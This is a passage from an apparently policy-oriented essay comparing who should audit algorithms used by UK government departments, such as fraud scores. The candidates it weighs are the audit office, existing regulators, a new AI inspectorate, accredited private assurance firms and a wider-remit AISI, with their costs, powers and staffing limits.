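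Both exercises went beyond testing models and improved systems that people use. But they looked for ways an attacker could get in, and even a secure program can wrongly refuse people. The same method might find some of these faults if someone gave a model the regulations and the code and asked where they differ. It might catch mistakes like the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation tool. A fraud score would be harder to check this way, since its faults usually lie in the data. Departments also tend to keep the code for such tools secret, although the next phase of the government's scans will extend to private code.

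### Who should audit the service?

The table compares five candidates for the job.

| | Skill | Access | Independence from the department | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Strong on records, less used to machine learning | Legal right | Protected by law | Recommends and reports to Parliament | Public money, for a few audits a year |
| Existing regulators | Uneven | Can demand evidence within their own field | Fairly strong, but most need government money | Can enforce particular laws | Moderate, if funded properly |
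| New inspectorate | Would have to recruit | Whatever Parliament grants | Depends on the law that creates it | Could block or withdraw systems | Probably the highest |
| Private firms | Varies, and hard to judge | By contract | Weak if the department is the client | None | A fee for each audit |
| AISI with a wider remit | Excellent on frontier models | By consent | Part of the same government | None | Specialists lost to model testing |

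#### The audit office

The best case for having a national audit office audit algorithms is that the Netherlands Court of Audit has done it. The main objection is that an audit office audits few systems, usually late, and cannot make a department stop using one. It would be better suited to auditing a large benefits model than a tool used by one council.

#### Existing regulators

The regulators favour this option. Computer Weekly reports that they would rather have a body to coordinate them than a single new regulator for all AI. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government should first give existing regulators enough money to do their work and cooperate. These regulators already know the law that departments must follow. The data protection regulator is also gaining powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses, which would help in a case like the fraud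 score.

Money is the main difficulty. Stephenson's commission received £17.1 million in 2012, then considered the minimum for its legal duties, and its budget had not changed since, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but it does not regulate benefits. Stephenson named social security, where departments use fraud scores, as one of the areas with weaker regulation. None of the three regulators who gave evidence that day can refuse approval to a system before its launch.

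#### A new inspectorate

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single independent body, set up by law, to oversee AI. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) adds that high-risk systems would need approval before use, and that the body could take systems off the market. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, also wants a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access to models for testing.

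The attraction is that one body could both find a fault and stop the system. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without their own regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom asked whether AI is more like electricity, a general technology that governments regulate through its uses. His comparison seems better for public services, because an inspector of benefits algorithms needs to understand benefits, and a regulator for the whole economy might give a council's scoring tool very little attention.

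Its remit could also exclude some harmful systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes AI systems as those that broadly "perceive, learn and act". That description would leave out Robodebt, which applied a fixed rule, and the EU's Act probably leaves it out too. The wait could be long, since the government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 and no bill had appeared when Rijo wrote more than two years later.

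#### Accredited private firms

The government has put its effort into private AI assurance, meaning services that measure and report whether AI can be trusted. Its 2025 roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the British market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and projects that the market will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Private firms could examine far more systems than any public auditor, and a small council could hire a firm for a single job.

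According to the roadmap, good firms are hard to tell from bad ones, technical standards are still developing, and firms struggle to hire people who understand both the technology and the law. Clients often withhold information that auditors need. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

The government considered three remedies: registering or certifying individual auditors, certifying particular methods such as a bias test, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individual auditors because it judged the market too immature for the other two. That seems right, since certifying a method that experts still dispute would give false comfort. UKAS, the national accreditation service, is working on accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO 42001, but that standard covers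 only how organisations manage AI.

Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that a group to develop the profession started work in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on qualifications. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, AISI and the National Physical Laboratory have the main role in innovation and measurement. The group's first tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills that auditors need.

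A regulator or audit office could hire the firm and bill the department, so that the firm would not answer to the department. The roadmap does not propose this. It treats assurance mainly as an industry to grow, and firms in that industry have to keep their customers happy.

#### AISI with a wider remit

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build this market. They think no other public body is better placed, although ministers would have to widen its remit first. AISI could maintain Inspect as a common testing tool, which would lower costs for new firms. It could also help write the requirements for auditors who work on critical national infrastructure, and UKAS could then certify the firms that meet those requirements.

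They do not want AISI to take on everything, because they consider its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for instance by having AISI lead the use of AI in the public sector. A rough calculation supports this concern. If each of the 70 or so tools that British departments had recorded by May 2025 took two specialists three months to audit, auditing them all once would occupy 35 people for a year, more than AISI's entire research staff in early 2024. AISI has grown a lot since then, but the auditors would have to be taken off work on frontier models that hardly anyone else in government can do.

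Supporting the market would cost AISI far less, but its help would mostly benefit firms that test language models, because Inspect was built for testing those models. Public funding also favours work on advanced AI. The roadmap's £11 million innovation fund is for the risks of "high-capability AI systems", whereas an earlier competition for ways to audit bias, which ended in March 2025, awarded a little over £500,000. The department could soon have several good firms to choose from to test its chatbot, but to audit its fraud score it needs a statistician, a benefits lawyer and a random sample of claims, and neither Inspect nor the new fund will supply those.
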